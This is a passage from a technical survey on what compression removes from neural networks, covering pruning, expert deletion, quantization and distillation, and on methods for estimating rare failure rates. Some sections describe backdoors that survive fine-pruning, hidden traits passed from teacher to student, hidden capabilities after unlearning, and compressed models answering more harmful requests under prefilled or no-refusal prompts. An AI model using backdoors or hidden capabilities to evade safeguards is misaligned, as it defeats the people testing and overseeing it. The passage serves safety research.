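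Simplified versions of the system have had mixed safety results. In *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (2019), Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues trained networks on their own table and found thousands of states in which the networks gave unsafe advice. But Julian and Kochenderfer also proved that a set of networks that advise pilots to climb or descend could never lead to a near-collision as long as the intruder flew level and the pilot responded promptly and within set limits. This held even though the networks disagreed with their table in about 5% of states.

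The proof failed once the pilot could take three seconds to respond. The networks might then advise a descent, switch to advising a climb because the aircraft was still climbing on earlier advice, and keep reversing until the two aircraft met. Adding a rule against a second reversal made the system provably safe again. So a small policy can differ from the original in many states without becoming dangerous, but a change in an assumption about its surroundings can make it unsafe.

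Engineers can also keep part of the original table. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes a hybrid that divides the possible inputs into boxes and checks whether the network is correct throughout each one. Where it can't confirm this, it stores the table's own entries, however rarely an aircraft needs them. In flight, the system checks the stored entries first and uses the network only if there are none for the current state. In an earlier version for horizontal turns, the network took up more memory than the stored entries did.

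## What compression removes from classifiers and language models

Much of the evidence on what compression removes comes from networks that label images or write text. For these networks, inputs take the place of states, and the number of similar inputs in the data replaces the visit count. Which data matter depends on the method. Retraining a pruned network uses training data, and a student network learns from distillation data. Some methods also need calibration data, a small sample of text or images that engineers run through a network to decide which parts to remove.

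A classifier assigns each input to a category. It has no closed loop, because its answer doesn't affect its next input. A language model has a closed loop because it generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. The text so far is the state, and the next token is the action.

### Errors that gather on unusual images

In 2019, researchers compared a group of pruned image classifiers with a group of unpruned ones, looking for images on which the two groups' most common answers differed. Using many networks matters because any two networks trained from different random starts disagree about some images, even without pruning. Pruning hardly changed average accuracy, but the losses fell disproportionately on a small set of images, which the researchers called pruning identified exemplars. Atypical and noisy images were overrepresented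 among these exemplars, which people also found harder to classify.

Some of these losses do little harm, such as a changed answer on an image too noisy for a person to recognize. Losses on atypical but clear images are more serious, because those images resemble a pedestrian on the motorway, which is rare but recognizable.

A follow-up, *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (2020), studied a yes-or-no classifier of face photographs. Removing 95% of the weights lowered overall accuracy only from 94.73% to 93.39%, a small drop that did not show how unevenly errors had increased across groups. The rate of wrong "yes" answers rose, in relative terms, by about 13% overall, but by 6% for women and 50% for men. For older men it doubled, from 1.12% to about 2.3%, though it stayed well below the rate for women, which was over 4% even before pruning.

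*Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy* (2022) traces such differences to the gradient and the curvature of each group's loss, the quantity that training makes small. If pruning changes the weights by Δ, a group's average loss changes by approximately

gᵀΔ + ½ ΔᵀHΔ

The gradient g measures how steeply the group's loss rises or falls as the weights change, and the Hessian matrix H measures how sharply it curves. Rare groups can have much larger gradients. Training on the average loss settles where the overall gradient is zero, which for a rare group with a share p of the data means

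p × g_rare + (1 − p) × g_common = 0

When p is 1%, the rare group's gradient is 99 times as large as the common group's. To a first approximation, the same change in the weights then changes the rare group's loss 99 times as much, though that loss may fall or rise. If the network has enough capacity to fit both groups perfectly, both gradients are zero and this effect disappears.

The 2022 paper describes a retraining method that largely removes the imbalance. *Balancing Act* (2023) instead limits how far any group's drop in accuracy may exceed the network's average drop. This works reliably on the training images but not on new ones, probably because a network can meet the limit by memorizing the few examples it has of a rare group.

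### Deleting a rare behaviour on purpose

*Fine-Pruning* (2018) uses the same effect to defend against backdoors, which are responses planted in a network that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. The method removes the units that stay inactive on ordinary inputs, then trains the remaining network further. This is close to frequency-based simplification, except that the engineer wants the rare response to disappear.

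In most tests where the trigger was meant to produce one particular wrong answer, fine-pruning eliminated the planted response. In a traffic-sign classifier where any wrong answer counted as a success, the trigger's success rate fell from 99% to 29%. Both the pruning and the further training contribute to this. When the attacker anticipated the pruning, the further training alone worked as well as fine-pruning.

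*Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) reports some newer backdoors that still worked at least 81% of the time after fine-pruning. Fine-pruning relies on the rare behaviour having units of its own. Pruning could also remove a safety response that depended on such units, but a response that shared its units with everyday behaviour would probably survive.

### Experts that the router seldom picks

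Many recent language models have separate parts for different inputs by design. In a mixture-of-experts model, most layers contain a set of small networks, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token. The layer's output for a token x is

y(x) = Σ g_j(x) f_j(x)

where the sum runs over the chosen experts, f_j(x) is the output of expert j, and g_j(x) is the weight the router gives it. Qwen3-30B, an open model that appears in many of these studies, has 128 experts in each of its 48 layers and uses eight per layer for any token. It therefore needs memory for about 30 billion parameters but computes with only about 3 billion at a time.

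Experts that the router rarely uses are natural candidates for removal when an engineer wants to save memory. *PRIME* (2026) found that 24.5% of Qwen3-30B's experts were almost unused on its calibration text. Some methods merge experts instead of deleting them, averaging their weights in proportion to use. *PRIME* points out that this is little better than deletion for a rarely used expert, which contributes almost nothing to the average.

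*Prune, Don't Merge* (2026) describes how, after an expert is deleted, the router picks from the remaining experts, so it falls back on whichever one it ranks next. How often the router used the deleted expert doesn't determine whether the replacement does a similar job.

Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, compared several ways of choosing which experts to delete. The simplest counts how many calibration tokens each expert receives. A second criterion, expert activation norm, adds up the size of the expert's outputs over those tokens. Their own method, REAP, averages instead of adding, and takes the router's weight into account:

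S_j = average of g_j(x) × ‖f_j(x)‖ over the tokens that reach expert j

Suppose one expert receives 100,000 tokens and contributes 0.1 to the output on each, while another receives 50 and contributes 2 on each. The first ranks much higher by frequency and by total contribution (10,000 against 100). REAP scores experts by their average contribution per token, here 0.1 and 2, so it deletes the first before the second. This resembles ranking a policy's decisions by what is at stake once a state has come up. But the size of an expert's contribution may not match the harm from losing it, since even a small contribution could determine whether a model refuses a dangerous request or answers it.

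The table gives average scores from Lasby and colleagues on coding tests, after calibration that included code.

| Model | Experts removed | Unpruned | Frequency | Activation norm | REAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 25% | 0.558 | 0.553 | 0.554 | 0.551 |
| Qwen3-30B | 50% | 0.558 | 0.452 | 0.530 | 0.541 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 50% | 0.580 | 0.308 | 0.487 | 0.515 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 25% | 0.636 | 0.516 | 0.623 | 0.624 |
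| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 50% | 0.636 | 0.010 | 0.580 | 0.619 |
| Kimi-K2 | 50% | 0.631 | 0.056 | 0.487 | 0.624 |

Pruning by frequency did as well as any other method when only a quarter of Qwen3-30B's experts were removed. With half removed, it scored slightly higher than REAP on maths tests, at 0.865 against 0.857. *FN-Prune* (2026) also cites earlier evidence that frequency predicts the damage fairly well at moderate levels of pruning. But *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (2026) reports that a smaller model, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, lost more than 10% on maths benchmarks even when it kept the most-used 75% of its experts.

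Deleting the least-used half left the two largest models unable to write code at all, a loss nobody would overlook. The losses that matter for rare dangers leave ordinary scores intact, and they depend heavily on the calibration text.

### What the calibration text leaves out

Lasby and colleagues also calibrated their models on ordinary web text instead of code. Coding accuracy collapsed, and several of the compressed models could no longer produce coherent answers to coding tasks. The choice of text mattered for every criterion they tried, including REAP.

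Rasymas and Kvedaras (2026) ran the same kind of test with languages in *English Calibration Erodes Lithuanian in Expert-Pruned Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*. They applied REAP to four models, calibrating on English text, Lithuanian text or an even mixture, and then asked the same 900 reading-comprehension questions in both languages. With a quarter of the experts removed after English calibration, the median loss was 1.7 percentage points in English and 21.4 in Lithuanian. One version of Qwen3-30B dropped from 94.3% to 93.3% in English and from 89.9% to 22.3% in Lithuanian, below the 25% expected from guessing.

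REAP doesn't favour frequently used experts, but its average covers only the tokens in the calibration text. If that text is English, an expert that contributes little to English sentences gets a low score, however much it contributes to Lithuanian ones. An expert scores zero if no calibration token reaches it. Lithuanian also depends on fewer experts. In the last layers, 55% to 72% of its expert selections went to eight experts, compared with 19% to 39% for English. Pruning with English calibration text deleted some of the eight that Lithuanian used most.

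English and Lithuanian calibration kept 90% to 94% of the same experts, so small differences in selection were enough to cause the damage. Calibrating with Lithuanian text reduced the average difference between the two languages' losses from 23.5 points to 3.0. English comprehension was 2.5 points better on average than after English calibration, though the models became slightly worse at predicting English text.

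This is the clearest example of language models losing a rare ability while keeping a common one. The loss is immediately obvious when the pruned models are tested in Lithuanian, because they switch to English, invent word forms and fail to stop writing, but it would not have shown up in a test in English alone.

In *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning*, however, Salim, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that English calibration worked well for gpt-oss-20b across seven languages. Rasymas and Kvedaras note that all seven are plentiful in training data, unlike Lithuanian. An ability may therefore be at much risk only if it is rare in training as well as absent from calibration, although the two studies also used different models.

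Adding the missing material to the calibration sample usually helps. In *Modality-Aware Expert Pruning for MoE-Based Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a model calibrated on photographs became poor at reading charts, and regained 13.9 points once the sample included suitable material. The method in *OMP-MoE* (2026), calibrated on maths problems, removed half of Qwen3-30B's experts, and the pruned model scored 0.898 on a maths benchmark against 0.891 for the full model. In *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026), removing a quarter of another model's experts caused no measurable loss on ARC-AGI-2, a set of difficult visual puzzles. The pruned model succeeded on 87 of 246 attempts and the original on 78.

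### Whether compressed models still refuse

Refusing a harmful request is the closest thing a chat model has to braking for a pedestrian. Most users never make such a request, and ordinary calibration text contains few or no refusals. Researchers test refusal by sending a model harmful requests and counting how many it answers. They often send harmless requests too, because a model that refuses everything would pass the first test.

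The studies by Lasby and colleagues and by Rasymas and Kvedaras didn't include such a test. In *SafeStart*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues (2026) tested a related shortcut, which keeps every expert in memory but runs fewer of them for each token. They kept the top two thirds of the experts the router would normally use, then sent nine models harmful requests along with an instruction not to refuse. The share of requests answered rose significantly in three models, while two others became safer. The largest increase was in Qwen1.5-MoE, from 46.6% to 65.0%. Accuracy on a general knowledge test fell by less than two points in each of the three models that answered more requests.

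The damage came almost entirely from the beginning of the reply. When Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues ran all the experts for the user's request and the first eight tokens of the answer, the increase nearly vanished, and the models kept most of the speed gain. A language model's output feeds back into its input, so a reply that opens with a refusal tends to continue as one, and changing a single token can lead to a completely different answer.

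Removing whole layers does more damage. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) deleted two to seven layers from four small models. The models refused 66% to 97% of unsafe requests before pruning and 29% to 51% afterwards. Some of this drop probably reflects general breakdown, because the models also lost nearly all their ability to do maths or call software functions. The test counted a reply as a refusal if it contained one of 27 phrases near the start, so a garbled reply without one counted as a failure to refuse, even if it was useless.

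After retraining, the pruned Qwen model began refusing again only if the data included safety examples. Irfan and colleagues found the same pattern in their student driving models. Retraining a pruned model only on everyday tasks may therefore restore its usefulness but not its safety behavior.

The effects of quantization are harder to predict. *Benchmarking Composable Compression Techniques in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) found that quantizing the weights of Qwen3-30B to about 4 bits raised perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well, by 0.7%. Pruning experts, which removed 19% of the model's parameters, raised it by 28.5%. But a model's refusals can change even when its general quality doesn't drop.

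Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested 45 quantized versions of six models. In nine of them, refusal of harmful requests fell by at least ten points while a quality score stayed within two points of the original or improved. In the worst case, a version of a one-billion-parameter Llama model, refusal fell by 68 points and the quality score rose by 8. The size of that rise suggests that the model's answers had changed a great deal. By contrast, versions with roughly 5, 6 or 8 bits per weight never changed refusal by more than 3 points when a language model judged the replies.

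Seven of the nine failures came from AWQ and GPTQ, two methods that use calibration text to decide how to round. Kadadekar didn't vary the text, so we don't know whether a lack of harmful requests in it caused the failures, and other results don't fit that explanation well. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) found shifts in refusal with plain rounding, which uses no calibration text.

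Kaya tested three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters compressed to 4 bits per weight. When the test supplied the first eight tokens of a harmful answer, Qwen2.5-3B continued it 24.2% of the time, up from 18.0% before compression. Llama-3.2-3B answered 34.8% of manipulative harmful requests, down from 45.0%, but it also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it hadn't become better at recognizing harm. Qwen3-4B showed no significant change.

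To find out why, Kaya applied modified versions of the rounding errors to the original weights. Shuffling the errors among the weights, which kept their overall size the same, produced varied effects that averaged close to zero. Reversing the sign of every error reversed the shift in refusal, and halving the errors roughly halved it. The shift therefore depends on exactly how each weight rounds, which would explain why earlier studies disagree about whether quantization makes models safer. It also means that frequency isn't the cause here, and that neither the number of bits nor a model's general quality predicts how its refusals will change.

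Responses to individual prompts can also change while the refusal rate stays stable. At 8 bits, where the rate didn't change significantly, between 3% and 10% of the prompts in Kaya's first test got a different verdict. *Uncertainty Drives Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* reports the same pattern for social bias in 50 quantized models. Up to 21% of answers flipped between biased and unbiased while the total stayed the same, and answers with high initial uncertainty were 3 to 11 times as likely to flip. A model can thus lose its safety response to one rare request and gain another elsewhere without changing the average.

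Engineers can also design compression to protect safety. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025) identifies the parts of a model involved in refusal and spares them. With 30% pruning, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model wrongly accepted 21.6% of harmful requests, compared with 35.3% under a similar method without the protection. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) instead removes the parts linked to unsafe answers, which lowered the rate of such answers to about 4% in two Mistral models. Both methods need examples of harmful requests to find the relevant parts, so, like any importance ranking, they protect only against dangers that appear in those examples.

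### What a student inherits from its teacher

Distillation is a purer case of the problem, because the student is trained only on the teacher's outputs. If those outputs never include a certain behaviour, the student presumably won't acquire it. Two findings from 2025 seem to conflict on this point.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, studied models trained to remove a dangerous capability, a process called "unlearning". Unlearning usually only hides the capability, and a few steps of further training bring it back. When Lee and colleagues trained a new network from random weights to imitate such a model, it learned the desired behaviour but not the hidden capability. Losing that capability was a benefit, but the same process could also leave out a rare safety response.

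The other finding is subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues discovered in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarizes the experiment. A teacher model receives an instruction to be obsessed with an animal, such as cats, and then continues sequences of numbers. A student model trains only on those numbers, which never mention cats. When asked about its favourite animal, the student sometimes names the cat, and may show the teacher's enthusiasm.

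The two results are compatible, because the students started from different places. Lee and colleagues' student began with random weights, whereas subliminal learning needs a teacher and a student that start from the same model. Some simple mathematics shows why this matters. Suppose that both start with weights θ, and that a small change Δ gives the teacher its trait. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about JΔ, where the matrix J records how the output responds to each weight. One step of training to reduce the squared difference moves the student's weights by

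η JᵀJΔ

where η is the step size. To see whether this takes the student towards the teacher, one multiplies it by Δ, which gives η‖JΔ‖². That number is never negative. Each small step therefore moves the student towards the teacher or leaves it no further away, to a first approximation, even if the input has nothing to do with the trait. With different starting weights, the difference in outputs no longer equals JΔ and the argument fails.

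Moving towards the teacher doesn't guarantee that the student picks up the trait, and researchers dispute how general the effect is. The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a training method that saves computing resources by adjusting a small set of added weights instead of the whole network. That explanation is difficult to check in OpenAI's models, where Cloud and colleagues found the effect most reliably, because their training procedure is not public.

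Lee and colleagues' own method, UNDO, lies between the two cases. It adds noise to a copy of the unlearned model, then trains the damaged copy to imitate the original. With no noise, the copy would keep everything, including what the engineer wants removed, and with enough noise, it would amount to starting from scratch. An engineer who wants to preserve rare safety behaviour has the opposite preference, because a student that begins as a copy of its teacher, or as a pruned version of it, is more likely to keep responses that the distillation data never trigger than one trained from scratch.

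But a student model can lose safe behavior it had before distillation. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) distilled harmless tasks into students that already refused harmful requests. The students became better at the tasks but more willing to answer harmful requests, even though the data included no examples of either answering or refusing such requests.

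The effect varies by type of safety. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compared models distilled from a reasoning teacher with ordinary instruction-trained models. Under neutral prompts, the distilled models agreed with stereotypes in 10.5% of cases, compared with 4.9% for the ordinary models. But they were better at protecting private information. When the prompt included examples of withholding it, they leaked it 5.1% of the time, compared with 22.4% for the ordinary models.

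Including the rare behaviour in the data worked for the pruned Qwen model, but it doesn't always preserve that behaviour. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) trained students on a teacher's safe refusals in several languages, and the students became less safe. The paper suggests that the text of a refusal doesn't reveal the complicated judgement behind it. A student can learn how its teacher words a refusal without learning to recognize the requests that call for one.

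## Estimating how often a simplified policy fails

Compression changed some language models' refusal rates by tens of percentage points, which a test of ordinary size can detect. Measuring a failure that happens once in 10,000 runs takes far more effort. The simplest approach is random testing, in which engineers run the policy many times under ordinary conditions and count the failures.

### How many random runs are enough

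Suppose a policy fails with a small probability p on each of n independent runs. The expected number of failures is np, and the actual number typically differs from this by about √(np). Dividing the second figure by the first gives the relative error of the estimated rate:

relative error ≈ 1 / √(np)

The precision therefore depends on how many failures turn up. It takes about 100 of them to know the rate to within 10%, and a policy that fails once in 10,000 runs needs a million runs to produce that many. ("Within 10%" means one standard error here, so about one estimate in three will be further off.)

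This is impractical for mid-air collisions. The world's jet airliners fly about 75 million hours a year, according to Katz and colleagues. At their rate of one collision per 650 million hours, collecting 100 collisions would take nearly 900 years.

Most tests of a rare failure end without a single one. That result still sets a limit on the rate, because a policy with failure rate p completes n clean runs with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate that is compatible with the test at 95% confidence:

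p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996. To show that a policy fails less than once in 10,000 runs, an engineer needs about 30,000 runs without a failure. The exact formula is better for very small tests, where the approximation is poor. Irfan and colleagues ran each compressed driving policy eight times per task, and eight runs without a failure rule out only failure rates above 31%.

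Testing a policy can easily take more runs than training it. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues used just under 300,000 runs to train a simulated humanoid to stand without falling. The finished policy fell about once in 110,000 runs, so even 300,000 test runs would have had less than a 95% chance of including a fall.

### Making the hazard common and correcting for it

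Importance sampling avoids the wait by testing dangerous scenarios more often than they occur, then correcting the result. It works as follows:

1. Describe each test scenario x, such as the road, the weather and the people nearby, and let f(x) be its probability in ordinary operation.
2. Choose a second distribution g(x), called the proposal, that makes dangerous scenarios more likely.
3. Draw n scenarios from the proposal and run the policy in each. Let c(x) be 1 if it fails and 0 if it doesn't.
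4. Give each run the weight w(x) = f(x) / g(x), known as the likelihood ratio. If the proposal makes a scenario 100 times as common, each occurrence counts for a hundredth.
5. Average the weighted failures:

estimated rate = (1/n) × Σ w(xᵢ) c(xᵢ)

The estimate is right on average because the proposal's probabilities cancel:

Σ g(x) × [f(x) / g(x)] × c(x) = Σ f(x) c(x) = p

This holds for any proposal that can produce every scenario where the policy can fail. If the proposal gives a failure zero probability, that failure is never sampled, so reweighting the samples can't account for it.

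In the earlier example, a hazard occurs once in 10,000 runs and always makes the simplified policy crash. An engineer who includes the hazard in half of the test runs gives each crash a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002. In 1,000 runs, the policy crashes about 500 times, so the estimated crash rate is about 500 × 0.0002 / 1,000 = 0.0001, which matches the true rate. The number of crashes typically varies by about 16, so the estimate is accurate to within about 3%. Random testing would need ten million runs for the same precision.

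The weights are only as accurate as the engineer's knowledge of f(x). If the hazard really occurs once in 3,000 runs, the estimate will be about 3.3 times too low, and running more simulations won't reveal the mistake. Engineers still need traffic records or similar data to estimate how often people walk onto motorways.

### Finding a good proposal

Uesato and colleagues derive the proposal with the smallest error, which samples each scenario in proportion to f(x) times the square root of the policy's probability of failing there. Engineers can't use it directly because they would need to know already where the policy fails, but several methods approximate it.

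The cross-entropy method starts with a family of adjustable proposals, such as bell curves with different centres. The engineer draws scenarios from one of them, picks out those that came closest to failure, and adjusts the proposal to make scenarios like these more likely. After several rounds, failures become common enough to measure. (Cross-entropy is the measure of mismatch between the current proposal and the ideal one that the adjustment reduces.)

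*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) used this method as the first stage of a driving test. A self-driving car follows a human driver for 60 seconds. The human driver's acceleration changes at random every four seconds, so 15 random numbers describe a scenario. With a second stage that turns the results into bounds, the researchers could check in about 400 seconds whether the crash rate was below one in 100 million. They estimated that random simulation would take 3.7 months, about 24,000 times as long.

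Subset simulation, a form of multilevel splitting, breaks a rare failure into a chain of likelier events. For a car and a pedestrian, the events could be that the car comes within 20 metres, then within 5 metres, then within 1 metre, and finally hits the pedestrian:

P(hit) = P(within 20 m) × P(within 5 m | within 20 m) × P(within 1 m | within 5 m) × P(hit | within 1 m)

The engineer first runs ordinary scenarios and keeps those in which the car comes within 20 metres. The engineer then makes small random changes to these to produce new scenarios, and discards any in which the car stays further away. A further acceptance rule keeps the scenarios in their natural proportions. The share of the remaining scenarios in which the car comes within 5 metres is the second factor. The engineer repeats the process at shorter distances until the car hits someone.

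If each of the four factors is 0.1, their product is one in 10,000. With 1,000 independent runs per stage, the relative error is about 9.5% for each factor and about 19% for the product. Random testing would need about 280,000 runs to be as precise as these 4,000. The advantage grows as failures get rarer, because a failure 10,000 times as rare requires only four more stages. In practice the advantage is smaller, since scenarios made by changing earlier ones are not independent.

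Both methods need a score that shows how close a run came to failure. Distance works for collisions, but Uesato and colleagues had only a pass or a fail for each run. They therefore used data from earlier in the policy's training, when it failed more often. They trained a neural network to predict from the starting conditions whether a given version of the policy would fail. They then drew ordinary starting conditions and accepted each with a probability that rose with the predicted risk.

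Getting within a factor of three of the true failure rate with 95% confidence took 15,000 runs instead of 510,000 for the humanoid, and 750 instead of 11,000 for a simulated racing car. The network's predictions can be wrong in absolute terms. If it overestimates every risk tenfold, it still selects the same scenarios, and the weights correct for how often it selects them.

The approach depends on the related policies failing in similar ways. Early versions of the original policy may have performed poorly on everything except the response that simplification later removes. Still smaller versions of the simplified policy might be more suitable, because they have probably lost the same response and others.

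Dense reinforcement learning, which Feng and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2023, trains the simulated traffic around a self-driving car to create dangerous situations. Simulated drivers learn nothing about causing a crash from uneventful driving, which makes up almost all ordinary driving, so the method removes uncritical states from the training data and joins up the critical ones. Frequency-based simplification also discards most states, but it discards them for being rare, so it would remove an encounter with a pedestrian and keep the empty road.

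### Comparing the original and the simplified policy

A failure rate alone doesn't show what simplification has changed, since the original policy may fail too. Engineers can measure the change by running both policies in the same scenarios, with the same random events, and averaging the differences:

estimated change = (1/n) × Σ w(xᵢ) [c′(xᵢ) − c(xᵢ)]

Here c′ records the simplified policy's failures and c records the original's. For ordinary random scenarios, every weight is 1. Runs in which both policies fail, or neither does, cancel out and add no noise.

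Suppose both policies crash in 50 of every 10,000 runs, because some pedestrians step out too late for any car to stop, and the simplified policy crashes in one more. Measuring that extra crash rate to within 10% takes about a million paired runs, in which both policies face the same scenarios. With separate random scenarios for each policy, it would take about 100 million runs per policy, because chance variation in the unavoidable crashes would obscure the difference.

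If neither policy acts at random, the two runs are identical until the policies first choose different actions. The engineer can run the original, check at each step what the simplified policy would have done, and start a second simulation only when the actions differ. The pairing weakens after that point because other drivers may react differently to the two cars.

The aircraft tests of Julian and colleagues show how much precision such comparisons need. Their first set of small networks had 374 more near-collisions than the original table. Even if each version had faced separate random encounters, the standard error of that difference would be about 58, so the difference was clearly real. The final networks had 21 fewer near-collisions than the table, and the standard error of that difference would be about 54. Both standard errors would be smaller if every version faced the same encounters.

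Testing only encounters is also enough to estimate the ratio of collision risk with a system to the risk without it. The rate of encounters affects both risks equally, so it cancels and doesn't need to be known. For example, Katz and colleagues cite simulations in which TCAS, the predecessor of ACAS X, reduced the risk of collision by a factor of about eight when one of the two aircraft carried it.

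Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026), in *From Research to Practice*, presented research on testing self-driving systems to 21 practitioners at a car company. The practitioners noted that one method, which looks for scenarios where two versions of a system behave differently, could help check new releases. The method doesn't estimate how often these differences occur.

### When the estimate is too low and looks precise

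An engineer who reuses the original policy's proposal for the simplified policy can miss the failures that simplification introduced, even if the proposal works well for the original.

Suppose gusts of wind push a car sideways, and their strength follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Under the original policy, the car leaves its lane only when a push to the right exceeds 4, which happens about once in 32,000 runs. The engineer centres the proposal on 4, so about half of the test runs fail, and 10,000 runs are enough to estimate the original failure rate to within about 2%.

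The simplified policy has also lost its response to strong pushes to the left, so its true failure rate is twice as high. But the proposal produces a leftward push of 4 or more less than once in a quadrillion runs. The test will therefore give the same rate as before, with the same narrow error range, and a paired comparison will show no change. Every failure is possible under the proposal, as required, so the estimate is correct on average. But that average depends on an event too rare to appear in the test, which would have a weight of at least 26 billion.

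Arief and colleagues prove that this can happen in general and demonstrate it in an artificial example with two separate regions of failure. The cross-entropy method with a single bell curve found only one region, and its estimates were about 50% too low. Its own measure of error, the variance divided by the squared mean, stayed below 5% over most of the range they tested. Multilevel splitting was 30% to 40% too low. With two bell curves, the cross-entropy method did well, but engineers rarely know in advance how many they need. (The failure probabilities in this example were also far smaller than any that matter in practice, down to 10⁻²⁴ and below.)

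A common precaution is to draw some of the scenarios from ordinary operation. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation*, start from the observation that test scenarios chosen for one driving system often work poorly for another. Their proposal is

g(x) = ε f(x) + (1 − ε) × (ordinary scenarios with a high predicted risk)

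where ε is the share of scenarios drawn without regard to the prediction. They also retrain the predictor on the new system's failures as testing goes on. Since g(x) is never less than ε f(x), no weight can exceed 1/ε, and the test will eventually find every kind of failure.

"Eventually" can be a long time. With ε = 0.1, a test of 10,000 runs includes about 1,000 ordinary ones, and there is only a 3% chance that any of them includes a strong push to the left. For failures that the engineer didn't anticipate, the limit of 3/n applies again, with n counting only the ordinary runs. In the example with the one-in-10,000 hazard, the 500 runs without the hazard can only show that other failures occur in fewer than about 0.6% of runs, a limit 60 times the crash rate that the same test measures to within 3%.

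A better proposal for a simplified policy concentrates on scenarios where the policy acts differently from the original. This covers failures that the original never had, because each of them has to start with such a difference. The engineer still has to generate the rare scenarios where the two policies differ.

### Bounds instead of estimates

Arief and colleagues address the problem by calculating an upper limit on the failure rate. Their method assumes that if the car crashes in one scenario, it also crashes in any scenario that is at least as extreme in every respect. Therefore, if the car is safe in one scenario, it is also safe in any scenario that is milder in every respect.

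The first stage collects scenarios with and without crashes. Every scenario milder than a tested safe one counts as safe, and everything else counts as a crash. The boundary between the two regions is jagged, so this stage also trains a neural network to draw a smoother one, then shifts the network's threshold until every scenario it classifies as safe lies within the proven safe region. The second stage finds the most likely scenario in each part of the assumed crash region and centres a bell curve on each. The resulting proposal distribution covers the whole region, and the estimate errs on the high side. A similar construction gives a lower limit.

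In the artificial example, the bounds contained the true rate even though the first stage used samples from the single bell curve that had missed half of the failures. In the car-following test, smoothing the jagged region reduced the number of bell curves required from 5,644 to 42, which made the bounds much tighter.

The guarantee depends on the assumption that danger increases steadily, and real driving systems often violate it. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) tested eight open autopilots in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* and found that most could pass a harder test and fail an easier one. Simplification could make this more common. A decision tree might brake for a pedestrian at 30 metres, where the danger is obvious, but group a pedestrian at 60 metres with empty road. The method would then count some crashes as safe, and its upper limit on the failure rate could be too low.

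### Rare outputs of language models

With a language model, chance can enter through the prompt, the reply or both. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) removed chance from the reply by always taking the model's top-ranked next token, then estimated how often random prompts would lead to a particular token. They used three small models and tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They measured the true rates with about 4.3 billion random prompts, but allowed each method they tested to run the model only 65,536 times.

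Importance sampling, which favoured prompts that raised the target token's score, was the most accurate. Wu and Hilton also tried a method that needs no example of the rare output, so it could work where nobody can find a prompt that triggers it. The method records the model's internal activity on n prompts, splits each record into two uncorrelated parts, and combines every first part with every second part to make n² artificial records. It was less accurate than importance sampling but better than random sampling.

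In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) found that importance sampling often estimated the probability of the rarest outputs as exactly zero. Their method, multilevel splitting applied to the model's internal activity, did best in most comparisons that penalized high and low estimates about equally. When low estimates were penalized much more heavily, Wu and Hilton's recombination method did best because it tends to overestimate. For an engineer checking whether a model has lost a safety response, a low estimate is usually the worse mistake.

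In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) kept the prompt fixed and let the reply vary. They sent five models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave only its most predictable reply to each, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when it replied 10,000 times to each. A refusal test with one reply per request can therefore miss most of the requests on which a model sometimes fails.

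To estimate these rates with fewer samples, Angell and colleagues made an unsafe copy of each model by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity. They sampled replies from the copy and weighted each by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. They used the cross-entropy method to choose how strongly to alter the model, and could mix in the original's probabilities so that any reply the original could give might be sampled. Their estimates matched those from random sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer replies.

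The same formula can compare a model with its compressed version using one set of replies. Engineers could sample and judge the replies once, then weight them first with the original's probabilities and again with the compressed model's. But if the unsafe copy was made from the original, it may rarely produce the harmful replies that compression has made more likely. The choice of prompts also matters, since rewording one request without changing its meaning raised Llama's estimated probability of a harmful reply from about one in seven million to one in 700.

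Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, measured how inaccurate a proposal's estimates can become when more outcomes count as failures. They had a small model write stories and estimated how often one would exceed a high toxicity score. Then they lowered the threshold, so that more stories counted as toxic, and recalculated the rates from the same stories. At the lowest threshold, the two methods with specially trained proposals underestimated the rate by 58% and 61%.

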